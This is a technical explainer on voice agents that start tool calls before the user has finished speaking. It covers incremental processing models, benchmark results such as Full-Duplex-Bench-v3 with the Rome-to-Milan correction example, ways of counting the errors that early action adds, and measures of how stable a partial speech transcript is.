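# Language agents that act before the user has finished: errors, revision and rollback

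## What it means to act on an unfinished request

A voice agent is a program that carries out spoken requests using a language model and tools such as a flight search, a calendar or an account system. A conventional agent waits until the user stops talking, turns the speech into text, and then decides which tool to call. Some newer agents search, call tools or speak while the user is still talking. This saves seconds, but the agent acts on a guess about what the user wants. Dialogue researchers use the term *incremental processing* for starting on input before it is complete, and they have studied it for more than 25 years (Kennington, Lison and Schlangen, *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, 2025).

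Suppose a user says, "Find me a flight to Rome on June first, no, wait, to Milan, on June third." Saying this at an ordinary pace takes a little over five seconds. The timings below are only illustrative.

| Time | Latest words | The agent's best guess | What it could already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | "Find me a flight" | A flight search, with no destination or date | Look up the user's home airport |
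| 1.3 s | "to Rome" | Rome, date unknown | Look up the airports of Rome |
| 2.3 s | "on June first" | Rome, June 1 | Run the search |
| 3.1 s | "no, wait" | Something in the request is wrong | Stop the search, or let it run and hold the result |
| 4.0 s | "to Milan" | Milan, June 1 | Run a second search |
| 5.2 s | "on June third" | Milan, June 3 | Run a third search |
| 6.0 s | (silence) | Milan, June 3 | Answer |

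Each entry in the third column is a *partial hypothesis*, the system's current guess at the user's words or intent before the request is complete. The last row contains the *endpoint*, the moment when the system decides that the user has finished speaking. The row at 2.3 seconds is the difficult one because the agent already has a grammatical sentence with every argument a flight search needs, and nothing in it looks provisional. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on a recording with the same two corrections. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 sent its search for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished.

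A *pre-emptive call* is a tool call that an agent issues before the user stops speaking. It is also a *speculative call* if the system treats it as provisional and can still change, cancel or discard it. The difference matters because many agents make pre-emptive calls with no visible way to take them back. Lin and colleagues found pre-emptive rates from 10.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime to 41.6% for xAI's Grok.

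### Three ways for a request to be incomplete

"Unfinished" can mean that the speech recogniser may still revise its transcript, that the speaker has more to say, or that the speaker is about to change their mind. An agent that starts early faces all three problems, and a solution to one may not help with another.

A speech recogniser, the component that turns sound into text, writes words as the sound arrives and replaces them if later sound fits other words better. It may write "four", then change it to "forty". Kennington and colleagues describe a traveller who asks for a train to Hamburg when the recogniser has so far written only "Hamm", which is also a German city. The user has said nothing wrong. A better recogniser would make this mistake less often, and a few more syllables are usually enough to correct it.

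When the speaker simply has more to say, the partial hypothesis is correct but incomplete. Kennington and colleagues give the example of a robot that hears "Hand me the green book on the left". After "green book" it can already turn towards the green books, and the last three words only narrow the choice. Such early actions usually remain useful, but later words can also change the request. "Cancel my order" sounds complete, but if the user adds "unless it has already shipped", the command becomes conditional, and an agent that cancelled right after "order" has done something the user didn't ask for.

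In *user self-correction*, users change their own request while speaking, as with Rome and Milan. Here the recogniser transcribed every word correctly, and the hypothesis was right when the system formed it. Better recognition would therefore not help, and high confidence in the transcript does not mean that the user will keep the request. The agent can wait, or it can be ready to withdraw what it has done.

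At 2.3 seconds in the table, the agent cannot tell whether it has misheard the city, or whether the user is about to add a return date or switch to Milan. Often it has heard correctly and the request is over, which makes an early start tempting.

### Why agents start early

People leave very little silence between turns. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) used video recordings of ordinary conversation to time the gap between yes/no questions and their answers in ten languages, including small unwritten ones. The mean gap was 208 milliseconds, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and the averages ranged from 7 milliseconds for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers.

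These figures make people seem slightly faster than they are, because the timing counted a nod or an audible intake of breath as the start of an answer, and yes/no questions get quicker answers than open ones. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, list older English measurements of 410 to 480 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, which found an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages. The number depends on what one counts, but all of these averages are below half a second.

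Listeners must plan their reply while the other person is still talking, because they could not reply as quickly as they do if they waited for silence before starting to think. According to Levinson and Torreira, people take about 600 milliseconds to begin naming a picture and about 1,500 to begin describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball. They also report a quiz experiment by Bögels and colleagues that comes close to showing this planning directly. The researchers recorded players' brain activity during questions that gave away the answer either in the middle or only at the end. Signals associated with preparing speech appeared within half a second of the point at which the answer became available, even when the question still had a second or more to run.

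People mostly hold back the reply itself. In Levinson and Torreira's model, the listener prepares a reply early but starts to speak only on hearing cues that the turn is ending, such as a lengthened last syllable. The listener can still change the reply until they start speaking. One would want much the same from an agent, which could prepare early but wait for signs that the user has finished before doing anything it can't undo.

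Agents that use tools respond far more slowly than people do. Lin and colleagues measured the time from the end of the user's speech to the sentence that contained the actual answer. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest of six systems at 4.25 seconds, about twenty times the typical human gap. The slowest, at 10.12 seconds, was a *cascade*, in which one program recognises the speech, a language model decides what to do, and a third program speaks the reply. The tools in this test were local stand-ins that answered instantly, so a real airline database would add further delay.

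Much of the wait arises because each step starts only after the previous one ends. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a conventional cascade, in which a tool cannot start until the user has finished speaking, the recogniser has settled its transcript, and the language model has written a tool request. The user hears nothing in the meantime. Levinson and Torreira note that between people, a gap of 700 milliseconds or more tends to go with an unwelcome answer. Users may not read a machine's silence the same way, but several seconds of it will hardly feel like conversation.

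An agent that starts while the user is still speaking can do some of that work before the user finishes. In the table, a two-second lookup that starts at 1.3 seconds finishes well before the user does. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain with OpenAI's real-time voice interface. On questions that need several searches, the delay fell from 4.5 to 3.6 seconds and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.0%. On personal-assistant tasks for a laptop, the delay fell from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds and accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.2%.

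That favourable trade came from an easy test. Hooper and colleagues took written requests and simulated when each group of words would arrive, and they note that benchmarks of this sort lack the hesitations and changes of mind of spontaneous speech. On the real recordings of Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) reports that a design that reasons and calls tools while it listens cut the mean time to the final response by 36.4%. The paper compares that design mainly with one that processes speech in fixed windows. Acting early does save time, which leaves the question of what happens to the work that turns out to be wrong.

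### A record of what rests on what

To withdraw a wrong guess, a system has to know what else it has built on that guess. Schlangen and Skantze worked out how to track this in *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (2009), and expanded the model in a 2011 journal article of the same title. Kennington and colleagues still use the model to frame their review.

The model treats a dialogue system as a network of modules. One module recognises words, another interprets them, and a dialogue manager decides what to do. Each module takes pieces of information from an input buffer, processes them, and puts its own results in an output buffer, from which the next module reads. A piece of information is an *incremental unit*. It can be a stretch of sound, a word, an interpretation such as "destination: Rome", or a planned action. Schlangen and Skantze define it as a tuple of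 seven fields, ⟨I, L, G, T, C, S, P⟩:

- I is an identifier that no other unit ever shares.
- L holds the *same-level links*, which relate the unit to others from the same module. The word "Rome" has a link to the word "to" before it.
- G holds the *grounded-in links*, which point to the units out of which the module built this one. "Destination: Rome" points to the words "to" and "Rome", and these point to stretches of sound.
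- T is the module's confidence in the unit. A special value, such as 0, marks the unit as withdrawn.
- C states whether the module has committed to the unit.
- S lists the later modules that have already looked at the unit.
- P is the payload, the actual content.

In the wording of Kennington and colleagues, a module can do three things with a unit. It can *add* one to the network. It can *revoke* one, which withdraws the unit together with whatever the system derived from it. And it can *commit* to one, which guarantees that it will never revoke it. (Schlangen and Skantze's own list has "update" and "purge" for what the receiving module does when units arrive or disappear.)

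Their running example is a recogniser that first hears "four" and then "forty". Put those words into a request for "a meeting room for forty people", and the change passes through the system like this:

| Module | Unit at first | Rests on | Once more sound has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | W1: "four" | The sound so far | Revokes W1, adds W2: "forty" |
| Interpreter | M1: number of people = 4 | W1 | Revokes M1, adds M2: number of people = 40 |
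| Dialogue manager | P1: search for rooms that seat 4 | M1 | Revokes P1, adds P2: search for rooms that seat 40 |

The recogniser sets the confidence of W1 to the special value and adds W2, with a same-level link to the preceding word. It does not need a list of the modules that have used "four". The interpreter checks which of its own units have W1 in their grounded-in field, finds M1, removes it from its internal state and marks it as withdrawn. The dialogue manager then does the same with P1. Units grounded only in "a meeting room" stay in place, so the system does not have to work out again that the user wants a room.

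How much trouble this causes depends on how far P1 had got. If it was only a plan, it disappears and the user never learns of it. If the search is already running, the system has to stop it or ignore its result. If the agent has already said "I've found a nice room for four", no operation on units can take the sentence back. Schlangen and Skantze allow for this by passing commitment backwards, so that once the system has acted in public, it counts as committed to the interpretation behind that action. A later revocation from the recogniser then conflicts with the commitment from the speech output, and they propose that the system correct itself openly.

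The model separates using a unit from committing to it, and much of its practical value comes from that separation. Schlangen and Skantze built NUMBERS, a small system for dictating numbers, in which the recogniser commits to its words only after two seconds of silence. The later modules still use each word as soon as it appears, and the system can give a short acknowledgement within about 200 milliseconds, whereas systems with a plain silence threshold typically need at least 750.

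The model also shows why the Rome example is harder than the one with the meeting room. When "four" becomes "forty", the recogniser starts the revocation and the links carry it upwards more or less mechanically. When the user says "no, wait, to Milan", the recogniser only adds words, because its transcript of "Rome" was correct. The interpreter has to understand from the added words that its own unit "destination: Rome" no longer holds, and start the revocation itself. Schlangen and Skantze's framework permits this, since any module may withdraw its own units given new evidence, but no link in the network triggers it. When a speaker merely continues, as with the book on the left, nothing needs to be revoked.

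### Starting over or carrying on

A module can process each new word in one of two ways, which Kennington and colleagues call *restart-incremental* and *update-incremental*. In their example, "the dog barks", a restart-incremental interpreter receives "the", then "the dog", then "the dog barks", and computes its result from scratch each time. An update-incremental interpreter receives "the", "dog" and "barks" one at a time, and updates its internal state with each word. Schlangen and Skantze had already drawn this distinction in 2009, and added that a restarting module must compare its new result with the old one to identify what has changed.

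Restarting is very practical because it works with any model, including one not designed for incremental input. It also makes revisions to the input easy to handle. If the transcript changes from "four" to "forty", the module processes the corrected transcript, and "four" has no effect on the new result.

A fresh run at every word repeats earlier work, so a request of n words takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 word readings. For a request of twenty words, that is 210 readings, against 20 for a module that updates. Running only after every sixth word and at the end reduces the 210 to 56, but the system notices things later. Language-model software can also store and reuse its work on the unchanged beginning of a text, but a correction to an early word makes everything stored after that word unusable.

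An updating module needs little computation but is hard to correct. Its state after "for four people" combines the contributions of all the words, so it can't handle a late change to the number unless the designer has provided a way to remove a word's contribution. Kennington and colleagues mention a model that avoids part of this problem by keeping a probability for every possible value of a slot and adjusting those probabilities at each word. The model never rules out a value completely, so later words can make any value likely again.

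### Whether language models can revise

Kennington and colleagues argue that today's language models are poorly suited to working incrementally because their processing is *monotonic*. In *Incremental Natural Language Processing*, Köhn (2018) calls a system monotonic if it may only extend its earlier output, and non-monotonic if it may also retract some of it. A language model reads text from left to right and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kennington and colleagues grant that someone can pause or interrupt the writing, but they say that what the model has written "cannot be changed given new input". They see a similar problem with input, because an incremental system should be able to revoke a misheard word and adjust its internal state. They add that developers train these models on complete sentences, which leaves them unprepared for fragments. They repeated the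 argument in a poster at the SIGDIAL conference in 2026.

According to Köhn's survey, every incremental component trades off delay, quality and the number of revisions. A component that is not allowed to revise its output has to be slow or leave some wrong output in place. If revision is allowed, the component can always match the quality of a system that waited, since in the worst case it replaces everything at the end. But this only works if the recipient can handle revisions. As Köhn observes, a loudspeaker cannot, because nobody can retract a sound wave. A payment service that has already moved the money has the same limitation.

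The argument is right about the model by itself but proves less about agents than it may seem to. When a user says "to Rome, no, Milan", the text includes the correction, so a model that has read the whole sentence can answer about Milan without deleting anything. Appending new words is enough in this case if the model has not yet acted. It is not enough when a word is misheard, as with "four" and "forty", because the wrong word stays in the model's input as though the user had said it. The surrounding software then has to either rewrite the input and run the model again, which is the restart-incremental method, or add a note that the earlier word was wrong.

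An agent can also revise its planned actions without the model changing any tokens it has already written. In Hooper and colleagues' design, every tool call has a number. To change a call, the model writes a new one with the same number, and a separate program that manages the tools replaces the old call. To drop a call, the model writes an instruction to remove it.

The complaint about training is well supported, and the problem looks fixable. Hooper and colleagues trained small language models on complete requests, then gave them the same requests in pieces. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 33.4% on the search questions, against 68.6% when it received each request whole. On the assistant tasks it scored 14.3%, against 65.6%. After training on examples in which text arrives bit by bit and early calls sometimes need correcting, the model reached 67.5% on the search questions and 62.1% on the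 assistant tasks. Most of the weakness therefore came from the training, at least for models of this size on requests as tidy as these.

Kennington and colleagues name *full-duplex* models, which listen while they speak, as one exception that "shows potential". By late 2026 there were quite a few of them. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared six, including OpenAI's GPT-Live and Google's Gemini Live, with a cascade that takes turns. Full duplex changes when new input can get in. A turn-taking system that has begun to answer about Rome may not process "no, Milan" until it finishes or something stops it. A full-duplex system can take in the correction mid-sentence and change what it says next. The correction doesn't change what the user has already heard or a search that has already been sent.

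The test results suggest that systems still struggle to react to speech in time, and that better timing does not by itself produce better answers. He et al. asked each system to correct a speaker's grammar between 50 and 300 milliseconds after the wrong word, while the speaker was still talking, and none succeeded. A network delay of about 1.5 seconds could by itself explain GPT-Live's failure, but the models that ran locally also failed. The turn-taking cascade scored highest on spoken tasks as a whole, with 38 out of 50, although it came second to last on timing.

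For tool calls, full duplex seems to help more by letting an agent wait without going silent than by letting it revise. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes an agent whose conversational component keeps listening while it fills the user's pauses with short remarks such as "Okay, I am here". As a result, it often talks over the user. A second component makes the tool call later, usually when the complete request is available. Even so, one turn-taking system did better than this agent on some measures, which the paper attributes to the fact that a system that waits for its turn makes no premature calls.

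## Identifying and counting the errors that early action adds

A system that waits for the user to finish still mishears order numbers and picks wrong tools. To count the errors that acting early adds, an evaluation has to establish which mistakes it can cause and how many of them the same system would have made anyway.

| Error | Cause | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| A misheard word acted on | The agent calls a tool before later sound has corrected the transcript | An argument that sounds like the right one, such as 4 for 40 |
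| A plausible but wrong completion | The agent guesses the rest of the request | An argument or a step that the user never mentioned |
| An outdated argument | The user corrects a value that the agent has already used | A value that the user did say, but then replaced |
| A request cut off at a pause | The agent mistakes a pause for the endpoint | A call that lacks part of the request, or a question the user was about to answer |
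| A duplicate or needless call | The agent acts twice on the same words, or acts on words that need no tool | More calls in the log than the request needs |
| Speech over the user | The agent starts an answer or a filler phrase too soon | Two voices at once in the recording |

Comparing a wrong argument with the user's words usually shows how the error arose. In *Duopra*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a user spelled out the order number P-O-9-9-9, but the voice agent misheard the letter O as a zero and looked up P0999. If a user asks for a restaurant table and the agent fills in two people because most bookings are for two, the argument is a wrong completion, since nobody said "two". "Rome" in the flight example is an outdated argument, because the user did say it. When training their agent, Chen and colleagues deduct 0.6 points for inventing a value or using one that the user has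 corrected, but only 0.3 for acting while a required value is missing.

Pauses cause errors even if the user never changes the request. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Book a flight to", then three seconds of silence, then "New York on March 5th". A system that treats 0.75 seconds of silence as the end of a request will close this one before it hears the destination. They also give an example in which the user does change the request, which could lead to a needless call: "Search for hotels in— actually, find me flights to LA."

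Duplicate calls are especially a risk for agents that repeatedly decide whether to act. In *Heard Enough to Act*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that makes this decision every 0.6 seconds. Without a safeguard, it could send the same search at each step once it had heard enough. They therefore trained it to enter a "hold" state after its first call in a turn and leave only for something new, such as a correction or a second request.

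The log of tool calls is not always enough to identify the error. If the agent searches for Rome when the user wanted Milan, it may have used an outdated argument, or it may have mistaken the pause before "no, wait" for the end of the request. Telling these errors apart requires a recording and a log with timestamps from the same clock.

### Full-Duplex-Bench-v3

Lin and colleagues built Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, published in April 2026, to test agents on speech of this kind. Twelve people, some of them non-native speakers with Korean or Russian backgrounds, received descriptions of situations and made the requests in their own words. Most used their device's built-in microphone. They made 100 recordings of requests about travel, finance, housing and online shopping. Each recording ends with 30 seconds of sound from the speaker's room instead of digital silence, so the background doesn't change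 abruptly when the speaker stops. Chen and colleagues count 66 recordings that need one tool call, 18 that need two and 16 that need three. The 12 tools are simulated, and each always returns the same result for the same input.

Five of the six systems take in and produce speech directly: GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live 2.5, Gemini Live 3.1, Grok, and Ultravox v0.7, whose weights are public. The sixth is a cascade of the speech recogniser Whisper, the language model GPT-4o and OpenAI's speech synthesis.

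To pass a recording under the main score, Pass@1, the agent must call exactly the expected tools with every argument correct. There is no partial credit, so one extra call fails the recording. GPT-4o judges the arguments and accepts harmless variants such as "Vegas" for "Las Vegas". It also accepts numbers up to 5% off, so an agent that ignores a user's correction from $1,000 to $1,040 can still pass.

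A run apparently also needs a reply to pass. Gemini Live 3.1 stayed silent in 22 recordings, though it had called tools in 19 of them. Three of the silent runs had perfect calls, and Lin and colleagues count them as lost passes. A real user who hears nothing will probably ask again, which may well produce a duplicate call.

| System | Pass@1, all recordings | Pass@1, self-corrections | Pre-emptive rate | Spoke over the user |
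|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 0.600 | 0.588 | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 0.540 | 0.353 | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 0.490 | 0.471 | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| Cascade | 0.450 | 0.176 | not given | 33.0% |
| Grok | 0.430 | 0.294 | 41.6% | 25.5% |
| Ultravox | 0.410 | 0.353 | 23.2% | 47.9% |

This table doesn't prove that early calls cause failed corrections, because the products differ in almost everything else too. Among the five speech-to-speech systems, GPT-Realtime called early least often and handled the most self-corrections, while Grok called early most often and did worst. But the cascade, which has to wait for a transcript, did even worse than Grok.

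A pre-emptive call is also not necessarily an error. When a user asks for three separate things, an agent can safely do the first while the user is describing the third. The pre-emptive rate counts that call the same way it counts a search for Rome.

An agent that calls tools early does not necessarily speak early. Grok made pre-emptive calls far more often than Ultravox but talked over users about half as often. Lin and colleagues explain that Grok tends to work silently while the user finishes. Ultravox puts a filler such as "Let me check on that" into 88% of its responses, often while the user is still talking, and only then calls a tool. Changing when Ultravox speaks should therefore reduce its interruptions without any change to its tool calls.

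### What 17 recordings can show

Lin and colleagues write that 21 of the 100 scenarios contain a self-correction, but the scores for self-corrections fit a total of 17 recordings. In table order, they correspond to 10, 6, 8, 3, 5 and 6 passes out of 17, and no other total up to 21 can produce the first score, 0.588. The scores for the other kinds of disfluency fit 29 recordings with fillers, 18 with pauses, 12 with false starts and 10 with hesitations. The remaining four self-corrections may have been counted in one of those groups.

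With only 17 recordings, each one changes the success rate by almost six percentage points. GPT-Realtime succeeded on 10 of them, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 82% for its true success rate. The cascade succeeded on 3, which gives an interval of about 4% to 43%. These intervals assume that the recordings are a fair sample of self-corrections in general, and 12 speakers are too few to ensure that.

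The ranges overlap, but both systems heard the same recordings, so it is fairer to compare them on the recordings that only one of them passed. If GPT-Realtime's ten passes include all three of the cascade's, there are seven such recordings, and GPT-Realtime passed all of them. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. If GPT-Realtime failed the three that the cascade passed, the split is ten to three, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. GPT-Realtime is therefore probably better than the cascade at self-corrections, but the totals alone aren't enough to be sure.

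Smaller differences mean very little. Lin and colleagues suggest that Google's update from Gemini Live 2.5 to 3.1 improved general robustness but not the handling of corrections. They base this on a drop from eight recordings to six. Repeating the test can change a score by that much or more. When Chen and colleagues ran every recording three times, the pass rate of one version of their agent had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points between runs, even over all 100 recordings.

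The sample does support the conclusion that none of the six systems was dependable enough in April 2026 to carry out a booking from a request that the user might still correct. The best one failed 7 of 17 corrections, and the top of the range for its success rate is only 82%.

### One request, six calls

The recording travel_19 is the one with the two corrections, from Rome to Milan and from June 1 to June 3. Lin and colleagues list when each system made its first tool call, measured from the end of the user's speech:

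| System | First tool call | Arguments | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 2.47 s before the end | Wrong | Right |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 2.27 s before the end | Wrong (Rome) | Wrong |
| Ultravox | 0.18 s before the end | Right | Wrong |
| Cascade | 1.79 s after the end | Wrong (Rome) | Wrong |
| GPT-Realtime | 2.55 s after the end | Right | Right |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 4.23 s after the end | Right | Wrong |

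The accompanying text credits only GPT-Realtime with applying both corrections, but the scores give full marks for arguments to Ultravox and Gemini Live 2.5 as well. GPT-Realtime was the only one that also answered correctly. (Gemini Live 2.5 shows that a right call can still precede a wrong answer.)

Ultravox called a tool 0.18 seconds before the user finished speaking and got the arguments right, so it had evidently heard everything it needed. The cascade made its call almost two seconds after the user had finished, but still used Rome, which the user had corrected. According to Lin and colleagues, Whisper had finalised the first part of the request before the correction arrived, and GPT-4o never received the rest.

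The time of a call is therefore separate from the age of its information. In the invented timings used earlier for this request, the user finishes at 5.2 seconds. A call made 2.27 seconds before the end goes out at 2.9 seconds. It can use everything the user has said so far, which is still "to Rome on June first", so its information is fresh but incomplete. A call made 1.79 seconds after the end goes out at 7.0 seconds. If its transcript stops at "June first", which the user said at 2.3 seconds, its information is 4.7 seconds old.

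Both calls are for Rome, but they need different fixes. The early caller could wait a little longer, or replace its search when the correction comes. Waiting would not help the cascade, because the missing words were never going to reach its language model. Its designer would have to change how later speech reaches the model, or stop the system from closing the request so soon. The cascade probably often mistook pauses for the end of the user's turn, since it talked over the user in a third of all recordings. In one, it began speaking 2.4 seconds before the user had finished.

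Developers of such agents should log when the agent sent each call and how far into the user's speech the call's arguments reach. The gap between these two times shows whether the agent acted too soon or its input was blocked or slow.

*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the endpoint from the "commitment boundary", the point at which a revisable interpretation becomes lasting state, a plan or a request ready for execution. In the cascade, the damaging commitment seems to have happened in the recogniser, well before any tool call, so a log that begins with the tool call would not record it.

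### Right in the end, wrong on the way

Many tests of tool-using agents check only the state at the end of the conversation. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes this *final-state evaluation* in the benchmark τ-Bench, where a task counts as solved if the simulated world ends up equivalent to a target state. The paper adopts the method but notes that it does not measure factors such as efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

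Scoring only the final outcome can miss errors that an agent makes by starting early. An agent might book a flight to Rome, hear the correction, cancel the booking and book Milan. If the cancelled booking disappears from the database, the agent gets full marks, but a real customer might have a cancellation fee and two confusing emails. *Prefix Executability* (2026) notes that an early invalid call can corrupt later state or force the agent into repair work that an outcome score does not reveal. *RASSG* (2026), which proposes a method for launching and cancelling tools while the user speaks, counts a stale execution even when the correct call follows. How often stale executions happen depends on how readily the agent launches tools.

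Suppose an agent handles the same 100 requests twice, once calling tools only after the endpoint and once with permission to call them earlier.

| Outcome | Waits for the endpoint | Starts early |
|---|---|---|
| Right result, nothing wrong on the way | 70 | 58 |
| Right result after a wrong call | 2 | 15 |
| Wrong result | 28 | 27 |

The agent's final-state score is almost the same whether it waits (72) or starts early (73), but checking each step shows errors in 30 requests when it waited and 42 when it started early. Whether this difference matters depends on what the 15 corrected calls did. Fifteen abandoned flight searches would waste little, but even one mistaken payment would be serious.

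Few evaluations collect the evidence needed to count the errors that early action adds. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 check the state of an outside system or the record of executed actions. They add that scoring the outcome can reveal a failure, but finding where it occurred requires evidence about the individual steps.

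Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 scores the agent's steps, and does so strictly. According to Chen and colleagues, a recording fails if the agent executes a call that the user's correction makes obsolete, even if the right call follows. A discarded search for Rome thus counts as much as a wrong booking. An agent that searches speculatively and replaces its searches properly would look worse on this benchmark than it is. It also cannot cancel a call, because the simulated tools answer instantly.

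Neither way of scoring suits an agent that starts early on purpose. A better log would keep separate counts of wrong calls that the agent stopped in time, wrong searches that ran to the end, and wrong changes that took effect.

### Subtracting what would have gone wrong anyway

In the invented example, the agent got 42 requests wrong when it started early and 30 when it waited, so the early start added 12 errors. Matching the runs request by request might show that 26 requests went wrong both times, 16 only with the early start and 4 only with the wait. The 16 are the ones to examine, but the 4 suggest that some results change from one run to the next. Running the waiting version twice would show how many such changes to expect from chance.

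Without this comparison, an error rate can make early action look responsible for errors that a system that waits would also make. Peng and colleagues report that 59% of the turns on which one version of their model called a tool contained no labelled occasion for a call. They also tested a system that waited for the end of every turn and then let a language model decide whether to call a tool, and about two-thirds of its calls were needless by the same standard.

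The early model made needless calls on roughly 250 of 1,499 turns, compared with roughly 490 to 530 for the waiting system. The early model's main weakness was missing necessary calls. It failed to call on about 120 of the 292 turns that needed one, compared with about 30 for the waiting system.

The needless calls thus seem to come mostly from misjudging whether a turn needs a tool. This is hard to judge even after the turn is over, since the waiting system made around 490 needless calls with a perfect transcript. Perhaps the labels were too strict, or a model with tools uses them too readily. Peng and colleagues used synthetic dialogues and trained each version of their model only once, so the exact rates may not carry over to real callers.

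The results also allow a rough split of the wrong arguments by cause. The language model got 17% of the arguments wrong when given a perfect transcript of the whole turn, 24% when the perfect transcript stopped at the moment of the early call, and 29% when given the early model's own, imperfect transcript. These figures come from somewhat different sets of calls, but they suggest that more than half of the wrong arguments were not caused by starting early or mishearing a word.

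Lin and colleagues did not rerun any of their systems with its calls held back, so nobody can do this subtraction for their benchmark. Several of their results suggest, though, that many errors have other causes. In the recording finance_18, a user asks, without hesitating or correcting themselves, to convert 1,000 dollars to euros, change the account that pays a credit card, and check the card's benefits. Ultravox converted the dollars to Nigerian naira, even though it made its first call more than six seconds after the user had finished, and the cascade converted dollars to dollars.

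Scores also depend heavily on the subject of the request. GPT-Realtime's scores correspond to 24 passes in 25 finance recordings but only 8 in 26 housing recordings. Early calls are unlikely to explain that difference, since every other system also scored lowest on housing.

*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, from a team at NVIDIA, provides the closest thing to a baseline. The team also ran Gemini-3.5 Flash on the benchmark as a turn-based model, and it passed 65% of the recordings, compared with 61% for GPT-Realtime in the same set of runs. A strong model therefore failed on 35% of the recordings even though it waited for the user to finish. This is only a rough guide, since GPT-Realtime might do better or worse than Gemini if it also waited.

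A comparison with typed requests is less useful for measuring the errors that early action adds. On the customer-service tasks of *τ-Voice* (2026), text agents such as GPT-5 complete 85%, while leading full-duplex voice agents complete 31% to 51% even with clean audio. That gap includes the effects of mishearing, awkward turn-taking and differences between the underlying models, so attributing all of it to early action would overstate the effect of early action several times over.

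An evaluation should also count the calls an agent fails to make, because an agent that rarely calls tools will make few premature calls. Chen and colleagues tested the system they had built their agent on, and it made a tool call in only 31 of 300 sessions. Just one session failed because of an extra call, but only 14 passed. Their own agent, which calls tools much more readily, passed 143 of 300. Of its failures, 58 had the right tools with a wrong argument, 56 had no call at all, 40 lacked a call and 3 had an extra one. An outdated search followed by a corrected one would normally count as an extra call, so this error was rare. The count may be slightly low, because a session with both a missing and an extra call is recorded only as missing a call.

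### Newer voice models

Later models have not raised the main score much. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba, gives Pass@1 scores of 0.56 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, 0.60 for SeedDuplex, and 0.57 and 0.54 for two versions of Alibaba's own model. GPT-Realtime had already scored 0.60 in April and scored 0.61 in the NVIDIA rerun. These tests used different set-ups and sometimes different judges, so the order of the systems means little, but none of the newer models is clearly ahead.

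These models have improved in other ways. SeedDuplex talked over the user in 4.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% for the best system in April. Some models almost always choose the right tool, with GPT-Realtime-2 at 96% and SeedDuplex at 98%, but their argument accuracy is only 66% and 73%, respectively. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports a larger gap for an open model, which scored 82.5% for choosing tools, 42.2% for arguments and 33.0% for Pass@1.

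A low score for arguments can come from misheard numbers, outdated cities, requests cut off at a pause, or values that the model would have got wrong even from a complete request, so the score alone does not show which error occurred. Neither the Alibaba nor the NVIDIA results list self-corrections separately or report how often the systems called early, so it is unclear whether the newer models would handle the Rome and Milan example any better. Playing each system the same 17 recordings twice, once normally and once with its tool calls blocked until the user has finished, would help answer that.

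## Measuring how stable a partial transcript is

An agent may book a room for 4 people instead of 40 because it acted before the recogniser corrected "four" to "forty". The risk of this depends on how often the recogniser revises its output and how long each wrong word lasts.

A recogniser looks for the word sequence that best fits all the sound received so far, so new sound can change even early words. *Estimating Word-Stability During Incremental Speech Recognition* (McGraw and Gruenstein, 2012) illustrates this with an imaginary recogniser transcribing the tongue-twister about Peter Piper. Its output changes from "tea" to "tea for", then "peter", "peter pie" and later "peter piper". Recognisers built on language models behave similarly. *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model on longer and longer pieces of the same recording. The number of correct words did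 not grow steadily, because new sound sometimes changed words that were already correct.

### Counting edits and timing words

Baumann, Atterer and Schlangen (2009) proposed ways to measure how stable a partial transcript is in *Assessing and Improving the Performance of Speech Recognition for Incremental Systems*. Adding or revoking a word counts as one edit, so replacing a word takes two. *Edit overhead* is the share of edits that the recogniser could have avoided by outputting each word of its final transcript once and never revoking it.

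| Step | Transcript | Edits | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | an | Add "an" | 1 |
| 5 | ein | Revoke "an", add "ein" | 3 |
| 6 | eins | Revoke "ein", add "eins" | 5 |
| 7 | eins zwei | Add "zwei" | 6 |
| 8 | eins zwar | Revoke "zwei", add "zwar" | 8 |
| 9 | eins zwei | Revoke "zwar", add "zwei" | 10 |
| 12 | eins zwei drei | Add "drei" | 11 |

The final transcript has three words, so three edits would have been enough. The other eight were spurious, which makes the edit overhead 8/11, or about 73%.

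Two more measures concern the timing of a single word. *Word first correct* (WFC) is the time from the start of the word until it first appears in the right place. *Word first final* (WFF) is the time from the end of the word until it stops changing, and it is negative if the word settles before the speaker finishes saying it. "Zwei" first appears at step 7, one step after the speaker begins the word, and becomes final at step 9, just as the word ends. Its *correction time*, the interval between first appearing correctly and becoming final, is two steps. Correction time is zero for a word the recogniser gets right at once.

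A word is "correct" here if it matches the recogniser's final transcript, even if the user said something else. Baumann and colleagues chose this standard to separate revisions from ordinary recognition errors, which word error rate already measures.

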